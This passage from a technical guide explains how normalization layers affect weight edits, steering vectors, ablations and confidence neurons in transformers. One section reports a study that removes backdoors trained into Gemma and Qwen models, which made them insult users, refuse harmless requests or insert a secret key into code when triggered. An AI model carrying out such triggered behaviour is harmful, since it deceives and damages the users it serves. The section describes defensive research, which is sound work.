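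You can check an edit ΔW to a matrix that reads LayerNorm's output by computing ΔW·diag(γ)·P, where γ contains the gains and P subtracts the mean. If the product is zero, the edit only adds the constant ΔWβ to the matrix's output, where β is LayerNorm's bias. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so P drops out, and if all the gains are nonzero, any nonzero edit changes the output for some possible input.

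### Sublayers with output normalization

Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. If A produces y = Az, the stream receives γ ⊙ y / RMS(y), where γ is now the gain of the output normalization. The normalization cancels any positive constant that multiplies all of A, but not one that multiplies only one attention head's part of A, because the model normalizes the sum over heads.

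To make a whole sublayer stronger or weaker, we have to scale its output gain instead. For the global scaling described above, we have to scale these gains as well as the embeddings. Gemma stores each gain as its difference from one, so halving a gain of 1.2 means changing the stored number from 0.2 to −0.4. OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the input to its sublayers, so for the global scaling we must also divide the weights that read this input by c.

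Deleting a direction from A doesn't generally keep it out of the stream. The component of the sublayer's contribution along r is proportional to

r·(γ ⊙ y) = (γ ⊙ r)·y

To make this zero for every input, A must be orthogonal to γ ⊙ r, not to r. With s = γ ⊙ r, the correct edit is

A ← A − s(sᵀA)/‖s‖²

The next table shows both deletions applied to y = (3, 1, 2, 0), with γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) and r = (1, 1, 0, 0).

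| Edit | Matrix output y | Added to the stream | Component along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2, 0) | (3.21, 0.53, 1.07, 0) | 2.65 |
| Delete r | (1, −1, 2, 0) | (1.63, −0.82, 1.63, 0) | 0.58 |
| Delete γ ⊙ r | (0.2, −0.4, 2, 0) | (0.39, −0.39, 1.95, 0) | 0 |

The more the gains vary, the less of r the usual deletion removes. The tangent of the angle between r and γ ⊙ r equals the gains' coefficient of variation, with each gain weighted by the square of the corresponding entry of r. If this coefficient is 20%, the two directions are 11° apart and the usual deletion removes most of r. At 100%, they are 45° apart. Embeddings don't pass through an output normalization, so r is the right direction to delete from them.

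The table also shows a side effect that using γ ⊙ r doesn't prevent. Neither deletion touched the third coordinate of y, but its contribution to the stream rose from 1.07 to 1.63 in one case and 1.95 in the other. Deleting part of y makes it shorter, and the normalization then enlarges what is left. If the deleted part accounts for a fraction p of y's squared length, the rest grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). The increase is only 0.5% when p is 1%, but it could be large in a sublayer that writes mostly along r. Setting the whole output to zero avoids this side effect, because RMSNorm turns a zero vector into a zero vector.

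It is easy to measure the wrong vector in a model that normalizes sublayer outputs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checks whether the recorded outputs add up to the change in the residual stream. In Gemma 2, outputs recorded before the output normalization failed this check, with a median relative error of 0.94. Recording after the normalization reduced the error to 8 × 10⁻⁸. Layer names are an unreliable guide to where to record, because `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the attention output in Gemma 2 but the MLP's input in Llama and Qwen.

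### Normalized queries and keys

Some models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys before comparing them. In these models, multiplying the query or key matrix by a positive constant has no effect. Without this normalization, doubling the queries doubles every attention score and makes the head concentrate on fewer tokens, unless we also halve the keys.

Rescaling weights before a normalization has no effect only if everything normalized together is scaled by the same constant. Qwen3 normalizes each head separately, so we can rescale one head's query weights without any effect. OLMo 2 normalizes the queries of all heads together, so rescaling one head's query weights changes the size of its queries relative to those of the other heads. In either model, we can sharpen or flatten attention by scaling the gain of the query or key normalization.

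Deleting a direction follows the same rule as for sublayer outputs. To stop a head from using direction a of its normalized queries, the query matrix's output must be orthogonal to γ ⊙ a, where γ is the gain of the query normalization. As before, normalization then scales up the remaining directions. If the deleted part held 36% of a query's squared length, the remaining directions' contribution to the attention scores rises by 25%.

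### Removing a backdoor by deleting a direction

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) removes known backdoors by deleting a direction from the attention and MLP output matrices. The paper tests this on Gemma 3 4B, which normalizes sublayer outputs, and Qwen3 4B, which doesn't, so its results indicate how much the missing γ matters in practice.

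They average the stream over responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, subtract one average from the other, and remove the part that lies along the ordinary average. This gives the backdoor direction b. Because b overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, the edit protects four such directions, which form the columns of a matrix R:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

A ← A − u(bᵀA)/‖u‖²

The edited matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the protected directions are unchanged. Kim and colleagues apply this edit from layer 12 to layer 34, recomputing activations after each layer. They also add a small correction to each MLP output matrix, because edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones.

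The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a secret key into code. Each behavior had two kinds of trigger, making six attacks per model.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before the edit | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Attack success after the edit | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Average loss of capability | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Change in next-token predictions on clean prompts (KL divergence, nats) | 0.03 | 0.11 |

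Four defences based on fine-tuning left average success rates of 5% to 69%. The defence that reached 5%, on Gemma, reduced the model's capability by 14.8%.

For Gemma, Kim and colleagues account for the output normalization in the correction step, using its Jacobian. Their deletion formula omits γ, so by the argument above, the deletion makes the matrix's output orthogonal to b, but not the normalized output that the stream receives. The edit still worked at least as well on Gemma as on Qwen. In the insult attack, the trigger had moved Gemma's activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along b, and after the edit they returned to where untriggered activations lie. So the part of b that survived must have been small.

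We can't tell from this how much γ ⊙ b would have improved the result. The edit didn't need to be exact, since it left the first eleven layers alone and a weakened backdoor signal may not trigger the behaviour. I would still use γ ⊙ b when claiming that a model can no longer write along a direction, because a low attack rate doesn't establish that.

The choice of b mattered far more. When Kim and colleagues estimated it from the last token of the prompt, without protecting the refusal directions, the insult attack still succeeded 100% of the time on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. Averaging over all generated tokens instead, again without protection, reduced these rates to 5.5% and 2.5%. A deletion can therefore fail because the direction was badly estimated, even when normalization doesn't cancel the edit.

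### Converting steering vectors into weight edits

In a Pre-LN model, adding v to the residual stream right after a sublayer is the same as adding v to that sublayer's output bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this to treat steering as one kind of weight change, alongside direct edits and LoRA, which trains small low-rank updates. Llama-style models usually have no output bias, so converting a steering vector into a weight edit requires adding one.

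In Gemma 2, a bias acts like a steering vector only if we add it after the output normalization. The normalization bounds the length of the sublayer's contribution, so increasing a bias placed before it eventually just shrinks the rest of what the sublayer writes.

*WAQS* (2026) covers steering that multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant, and folds both operations into a neighbouring weight matrix and its bias. If the vector comes out of a normalization layer, the next matrix that reads it can absorb both operations. If the steering matrix is diagonal, the normalization layer's gain can absorb it instead. RMSNorm has no bias to absorb the constant, so the constant still has to go into the biases of the matrices that read the vector.

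Unlike a vector added to the residual stream, a steering vector added to a normalization layer's output isn't weakened when the stream has a large norm. But it directly affects only the sublayer that reads that output, and it reaches later sublayers only through what that sublayer writes to the stream.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Steering the input can mimic changes to the MLP's input matrices, but not changes to its output matrix. They therefore steer after the MLP's output is added to the residual stream, using a small trained network at every layer.

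Their main derivation starts from the vector that enters the MLP, after any normalization. An optional step in the appendix multiplies a change in the stream by the LayerNorm Jacobian to get the change in that vector. This step weakens the equivalence between steering and weight edits. Ignoring biases, doubling the MLP's input matrices has the same effect as doubling its input. But steering the stream before a normalization can't double that input, because the normalization fixes the vector's length before applying the gain.

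On six reasoning and question-answering tasks, Adila and colleagues report average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. ReFT, an earlier steering method, scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning with the same share of parameters trained. A single trained vector per layer came within 1.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These results support their choice of where to steer, but they don't test the approximation that leaves out normalization, because they trained the adapters by gradient descent inside the complete model, where the gradients include the effect of every normalization layer.

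Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, need no training. For each attention head's output matrix, and each MLP neuron's column of output weights, they compute

ΔA = λ·v̂k̂ᵀ, with k̂ = Aᵀv̂/‖Aᵀv̂‖

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Substituting k̂ shows that the edit simply rescales what the component already writes along v̂:

A + ΔA = (I + (λ/‖Aᵀv̂‖)·v̂v̂ᵀ)A

When λ = −‖Aᵀv̂‖, this edit is the directional deletion from earlier in this section. The strength λ depends on how closely the component's average output aligns with v̂, and is zero when the alignment is weak.

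Sun and colleagues report gains of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness over the best steering baseline, and a 12.2% greater reduction in reasoning length, all at matched performance on other tasks. The models they tested use RMSNorm, so no part of v̂ was lost to mean subtraction.

The derivation assumes a standard pre-normalization transformer, but one of the two models in the truthfulness test was Gemma 2 2B. In that model, an edit along v̂ in an output matrix reaches the stream roughly along γ ⊙ v̂ and somewhat rescales everything else the sublayer writes. The edit still gave higher truthfulness than all three steering baselines, with comparable performance on other tasks. As with the backdoors, it changed behaviour even though its direction was slightly wrong.

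## Edits that act only through the normalization factor

A vector that no matrix reads from the residual stream can still affect the output, because it lengthens the stream and normalization then divides everything else by a larger number. The section on folding showed this for a single sublayer. At the final normalization, just before the unembedding, the larger divisor shrinks all the logits together, so the model becomes less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

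### Two logits that shrink together

Suppose a model uses RMSNorm, its final residual stream has length 100, and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with logits 4 and 2. We add a vector that is at right angles to the stream and that the unembedding maps to zero.

| Length added | Length of the stream | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
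| 100 | 141 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 300 | 316 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 55% |

As the added vector gets longer, token A's lead shrinks towards zero, but A always stays ahead. The second row gives the same probabilities as sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1.41. An experimenter who always takes the most likely token would see identical text in all four rows and record a null result, even though the probabilities had changed a lot.

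Conversely, if the stream contains a long component that the unembedding ignores, removing it scales up every logit and makes the model more confident.

With LayerNorm, the ranking can change because the edit doesn't shrink the amount that the bias β adds to each logit. Suppose A's logit of 4 consists of 5 from the stream and −1 from β, and B's logit of 2 consists of 1 from each. Adding a vector of length 300 lowers A's logit to 0.58 and B's to 1.32, so B overtakes A.

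If we add the vector earlier in the model, it weakens the input to every later sublayer, and the ranking can change even with RMSNorm. For example, if every token's stream becomes 41% longer, the queries and keys are both divided by 1.41, apart from any biases. In a model that doesn't normalize queries and keys, this halves the attention scores and spreads attention over more tokens.

### Confidence neurons

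Some models appear to use this effect themselves. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies its activation by a fixed vector of output weights and adds the result to the stream, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons with unusually large output weights. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that still has them is probably useful. One such neuron had almost no direct influence on the ranking of tokens, but raising its activation sharply increased LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over tokens. Another neuron had the opposite effect. Researchers call both kinds entropy neurons or confidence neurons.

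Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They multiplied the output weights of each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small by the unembedding matrix to see how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit. Changing all the logits by nearly the same amount barely affects the probabilities. They selected six neurons with nearly equal effects on all the logits and large output weights.

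To separate the two routes by which a neuron can act, they replaced its activation with its average value and measured the absolute change in the model's loss in two ways. For the total effect, the final LayerNorm recomputed its divisor after the replacement. For the direct effect, the divisor stayed at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through the final normalization is then

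1 − (direct effect / total effect)

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct effect was about the same size as the total effect. For the six confidence neurons, the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. The results for the random neurons suggest that most writes to the final stream act through their direction, and that only unusual edits act mainly through the divisor.

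Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to order the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response drops to almost nothing at around the 755th direction. The confidence neurons are unusual because they write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that. After folding, the all-ones direction is one of these, but writing into it can't change the divisor because LayerNorm removes it before computing the divisor. Writing into the others lengthens the stream and so increases the divisor.

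The share of the effect that passes through the final normalization was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. These figures are ratios of average absolute changes, so they don't split the effect exactly between the two routes. For instance, if the routes push the loss in opposite directions on some tokens, the ratio understates how much happens through the divisor.

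Differences in training may explain some of the variation between models. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, and found that the version with dropout had a more pronounced set of directions that the unembedding ignores. Large output weights are not a reliable sign of a confidence neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B these neurons have smaller output weights than other neurons, and selected them by how evenly they change the logits and how much they write into the ignored directions.

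A single confidence neuron can matter a lot on some text. Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Models usually become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy the first pass. Stolfo and colleagues tested this neuron by giving the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its first-pass average, entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70%.

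Something similar happens in models with RMSNorm. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes "residual sinks", a few fixed coordinates of the stream with very large values. They increase the divisor and so shrink all the other coordinates, while small entries in the gain γ limit the direct effect of the large values on the next sublayer. Deleting a coordinate can therefore change the sublayer's input substantially even if the coordinate's gain is near zero. If it holds 75% of the stream's squared length, deleting it doubles everything else that the sublayer reads.

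### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

An edit that acts only through the divisor should stop working in a model whose divisor never changes. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made such a model from GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a sample of text. With a constant divisor, the whole layer can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

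Making all the replacements at once broke the model, and further training didn't repair it. Heimersheim instead removed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. He treated the normalization for queries and keys separately from the one for values, which was more sensitive. The first token and end-of-text tokens needed their own constant at first, because their standard deviations are much larger.

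The process took about 500 million tokens of training and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the text collection used for the fine-tuning, compared with 2.966 for a control model that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. On the Pile, a broader collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850, respectively. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

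In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Larger models were harder to keep stable, so the researchers added a training penalty that pushes the standard deviations of different tokens towards the same value. The last column shows the gap on a version of the Pile that excludes tokens absent from OpenWebText.

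| GPT-2 model | Loss with LayerNorm (control) | Loss without LayerNorm | Gap on OpenWebText | Gap on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The filtering makes a large difference for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, its average loss without LayerNorm was 130, almost entirely because of three sequences containing tokens or token combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. Some tokens in those sequences had losses above a million. A final LayerNorm prevents losses that large because it bounds the logits.

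*What changed without LayerNorm*

In the version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large output weights and pushed all the logits about equally, but replacing the activations of the top three with their averages changed neither entropy nor loss. In the original model, the same replacement lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. The algebra predicts this difference, since a vector that the unembedding maps to zero can't affect the logits if the divisor is constant.

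The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons explain only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

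Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a token's logit by dividing the component's output by the final LayerNorm's original divisor and multiplying by the unembedding. The true direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract the component from the final residual stream and normalize again. For attention heads, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and 58% in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the two calculations are the same.

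Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output, and attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. LayerNorm had seemed a likely source of error in the estimate because its gradient is zero in the direction of the residual stream vector. On 480 prompts that required the model to choose between two names, the error was slightly higher without LayerNorm than in the control, by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.082. Other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the MLPs, probably contribute more to the error, at least for this task.

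*What the comparison can show*

These experiments show that a GPT-2 model can learn to work almost as well without LayerNorm. But freezing every divisor without retraining breaks the model, so they don't show that the original model makes little use of LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it, which fits the evidence better.

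Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it is risky to treat the new model as the original minus its LayerNorms. Confidence neurons weakened even in the control, which kept every LayerNorm. Comparing the new model with the control is therefore more informative than comparing it with the original, but this doesn't account for how a model adapts to losing its LayerNorms. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream reaches about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between roughly 300 and 500 without it. If a steering vector works only in the version without LayerNorm, the reason could be the constant divisor or any of these other changes.

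It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond smaller GPT-2 models. A blog post by the same team, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 XL have about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 Small and raise confidence instead of lowering it. Newer removal methods may leave the mechanism in place. The method in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) phases out the internal normalization layers together but by default keeps the final one, through which confidence neurons act.

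### Why an ablated component can look unimportant

Researchers often test a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on unrelated text (resampling). Later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair, so an important component can seem unimportant because ablating it barely changes the model's answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the final normalization causes some self-repair by itself.

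Consider an attention head in the last layer whose output affects nothing except the final stream. Let S be the final normalization's divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards. The correct token's logit, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the old divisor. If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term enlarges what the other components contribute.

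Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation removes that contribution. The remaining 9.5 from the other components is then multiplied by S/S′.

| S/S′ | Logit after ablation | Apparent effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.02 | 9.69 | 0.31 |
| 1.05 | 9.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.06 | 10.07 | −0.07 |

A 2% change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution, a 5% change hides nearly all of it, and a 6% change makes the head appear harmful.

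The change in the divisor depends on the direction of the head's output as well as its length. If the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 10, removing an output at right angles to the rest of the stream gives a ratio of only 1.005. If the output has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the stream, the ratio is 1.048. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too, so their outputs point in similar directions. If so, ablation would understate a head's effect most on the tokens where the head contributes most.

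Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with the average output, and 100% when it was replaced with zeros. In another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization could have caused this. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the divisor fixed during an ablation. The same mechanism applies to RMSNorm.

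Across several models, they estimate that the final normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, again on the top 2% of tokens. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, partly because they handled extreme values by limiting each token's percentage to between 0% and 100%. Raising every negative value to zero gives a positive average even if the positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. They describe the figure as directional, and elsewhere in the paper they call it a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect.

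*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help supply "Mary", but ablating all three lowers its lead over "John" only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because other heads take over. Holding LayerNorm's divisors fixed made these backup heads stand out more clearly, so changes in the divisor probably don't explain why they take over.

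In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. Of 81 later components, 52 acted as "counterweights", which oppose those neurons even without an intervention. Weakening the neurons also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. Renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked.

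These results may be compatible with the 30% estimate. Rushing and Nanda measured one token's logit against the vocabulary average, whereas both later studies used tasks that depend on the gap between competing answers. Rescaling changes a gap in proportion to its size. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.05 to a gap of 2.57. Ahmad and colleagues also swapped in activations from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, which probably changes the residual stream's norm less than deleting a whole head does.

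## Testing whether normalization explains a null result

Normalization is one of several possible reasons that an edit has no measurable effect. The code may also have a bug, the vector may not represent the intended concept, or the measurement may be too coarse to detect a real change. The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each relies on the earlier ones having passed.

### Did the edit reach the stream?

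You can measure what an edit changes in the residual stream by running the model on the same prompt with and without the edit, saving the stream at the edited layer both times, and subtracting the unedited stream from the edited one. For a steering vector, the difference should be αv at every token you meant to steer and zero elsewhere. For an edit to a matrix that writes to the stream, it should equal the change in the matrix's output. An edit to a matrix that reads from the stream doesn't change the stream until its sublayer writes, so the comparison should use the matrix's own outputs.

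If the difference is zero where it shouldn't be, the code probably has a bug. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* describes two typical bugs with hooks, the functions that change an activation while the model runs. Either the programmer never registered the hook, or the hook acts on a tensor that the model has already replaced. The guide also warns about dropout, which makes two runs differ even without an edit.

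Low precision can also erase a small edit. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists the sums in the residual stream among the values rounded this way. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to an entry of 1.5 leaves it at 1.5. A steering vector at 0.1% of the stream's length would lose most of its entries to this rounding. Running the experiment in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

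Small changes in the output may also be only rounding error. According to TransformerLens, running one model through two libraries typically gives differences below 0.00005 in 32-bit precision and below 0.01 in BF16. Repeating the run in 64-bit precision can show whether a doubtful difference is real, because rounding error shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude while a real effect stays the same size.

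### Measuring on both sides of the norm

The next step is to measure the relative change in the vector just before and just after the next normalization. An edit of length 50 to a stream of length 100 is a 50% change before normalization. After normalization, the change is 46% if the edit is at right angles to the stream, but 15% if its cosine similarity with the stream is 0.9. It helps to measure again after the gain γ, which can shrink the change further.

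| Before the norm | After the division | After the gain | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | α is too small for this stream |
| Large | Small | Small | The edit lies mostly along the stream, or along 1 in a LayerNorm model |
| Large | Large | Small | The gain is near zero on the coordinates that the edit uses |
| Large | Large | Large | This norm didn't cancel the edit |

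If the change survives the first norm, repeating the measurement at later norms can show whether it fades there. It may fade as the residual stream grows, or because later components compensate for it (self-repair). If it is still present at the final norm, the output probabilities are worth checking before concluding that the vector failed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of concept words can rise a lot and still be too low for the words to appear in sampled text.

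### Removing the mean, bypassing the norm and matching the angle

The next test repeats the experiment with the centred vector Pv. In a Pre-LN model with LayerNorm, v and Pv must give the same logits at the same α, so this comparison only checks the code. Rescaling Pv to the original length of v then tests whether mean subtraction had weakened v too much. If the behaviour now appears, the inert share explains the failure. At the small inert shares that are probably typical, the rescaling is too slight to change a null result. Under RMSNorm, v and Pv are different edits, and a difference in results shows only that the mean component mattered.

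Adding the vector after the norm bypasses both the mean subtraction and the division, but comparing this with adding it before the norm is fair only if the effective strengths match. Ignoring the gain, a norm multiplies a small edit at right angles to the stream by √d/‖x‖. With d = 4,096 and a stream of length 640, this is a tenfold reduction, so the same αv is ten times as strong after the norm as before it. If the edit works after the norm, the next step is to test ten times the original α before the norm. If that works too, the original edit was too weak. If no strength works before the norm, the vector may lie along the all-ones vector in a LayerNorm model, or it may do harm in later sublayers, which receive an addition to the stream but not an addition to one norm's output.

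Steering strength also confounds comparisons between layers, because the right coefficient depends heavily on the residual stream's norm at each layer, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes. If steering works at layer 5 but fails at layer 25, the reason may be only that the same α rotated a larger-norm stream by a smaller angle. Choosing α for each layer, and if necessary each token, to give the same angle removes this ambiguity. At large angles, it is better to let the norm grow than to restore it, because restoring it did more damage to fluency and general knowledge in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments.

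### Random vectors and a vector known to work

If an edit rotates the residual stream by a reasonable angle but still has no effect, it needs to be compared with vectors that are expected to fail and one that is expected to work.

Random vectors, centred if the model uses LayerNorm, give the baseline effect, which may not be zero. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Their vector raised the score by 4.23, while 320 random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, so an effect of 1 would have been a null result in this experiment. A longer residual stream shrinks every logit gap, which would produce a rise like the random vectors' wherever the model initially prefers the sycophantic answer.

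Luo and colleagues didn't match the vectors by length. For each one, they searched for the α that changed next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11. For small edits,

KL ≈ ½ α² · vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, and so disturb the model to very different degrees.

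Matching KL is especially useful for a null result because it compensates for any weakening by normalization. If v reaches the target KL and the behaviour still doesn't change, normalization hasn't cancelled v, although v may only have changed the model's confidence. If the KL stays near zero even at a very large α, either the edit isn't reaching the residual stream or v lies along the all-ones direction in a LayerNorm model.

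Testing −v also takes little compute, and it helps separate the effect of the divisor from the effect of direction. When v is at right angles to the stream, v and −v lengthen the stream equally, so an effect that comes only from the divisor has the same sign for both. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the reversed vector changed the score by −3.90, so most of the effect came from direction.

Controls made by randomly swapping the labels within training pairs are riskier because they can resemble the real vector closely enough to make a working vector look ineffective. A quarter of those that Luo and colleagues built had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed it were above 0.8.

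Adding a vector known to work at the same layer and tokens, through the same code and at the same angle, tests the rest of the setup. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed their full set of comparisons in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If such a vector also fails, the problem may be the layer, the strength or the code. If it works, mixing it with random vectors shows how weak a version the experiment can still detect.

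In the sycophancy experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect at the same KL. That is one behaviour at one layer of one model, but it suggests that a moderately inaccurate vector should still have some effect, though a weaker one.

### The placebo test

In a LayerNorm model, c·1 is a natural placebo. Setting c = α‖v‖/√d makes it exactly as long as the steering edit.

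| Model | Logits don't change | Logits change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN with LayerNorm | Expected, provided the stream itself changed | Rounding, or something reads the stream without LayerNorm |
| Pre-LN with RMSNorm | The edit probably never reached the stream | Expected |

The condition in the first cell matters because a hook that never runs also leaves the logits unchanged. Under RMSNorm, c·1 is a good check that the hook runs, but it isn't a placebo. A model converted from LayerNorm to RMSNorm belongs in the second row.

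When c is large, rounding can produce a false effect. BF16 stores seven binary digits after the leading one. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes the usual rounding rule, which picks the nearest available number or, in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0. The gap between available numbers doubles at every power of two. It is 0.5 between 64 and 128, 2 between 256 and 512, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. The table applies this rounding to x = (3, 1, −1, 1) and assumes that LayerNorm itself computes in higher precision.

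| c | x + c·1 after rounding to BF16 | LayerNorm output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| 16 | (19, 17, 15, 17) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| 256 | (260, 256, 255, 256) | (1.69, −0.39, −0.91, −0.39) |
| 1,024 | (1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 1,024) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

At c = 256, the output is visibly different. At c = 1,024, the four entries are identical, so the information in x is lost. Someone who saw only the logits might conclude that the all-ones direction strongly affects the model.

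The same thing happens on a realistic scale. If a stream's entries have a standard deviation of 1 and we add 100 to each, the rounding errors have a typical size of 0.14. LayerNorm removes the 100 but leaves these errors, which turn the stream by about 8°, more than many deliberate edits do. With c = 1, which makes the placebo as long as the stream, the errors are less than half a percent of the stream's length. In 32-bit precision, the errors are 65,536 times smaller, so rerunning the placebo in that format shows whether rounding caused its effect.

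The mean subtraction is the weak point because it removes the large shared part of the entries but leaves the errors. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a related difference for vectors with one huge entry. RMSNorm's own rounding error stays bounded regardless of the other entries, whereas LayerNorm's depends on their size.

### A case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

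Few published studies trace a weak steering result to a particular norm. One is *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors to improve a model's mathematics. Each run trained one vector at one layer, with all the model's weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at most layers greatly raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks, but those at layers 23 and 24 did not.

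| Vector added after layer | Sampling at temperature 1 | Always taking the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

Both vectors beat the unsteered model, so this result is weak rather than null. More than half of the gap between layers 24 and 25 disappears without random sampling. The weaker vectors may therefore have done worse partly because they left the model less confident in good answers.

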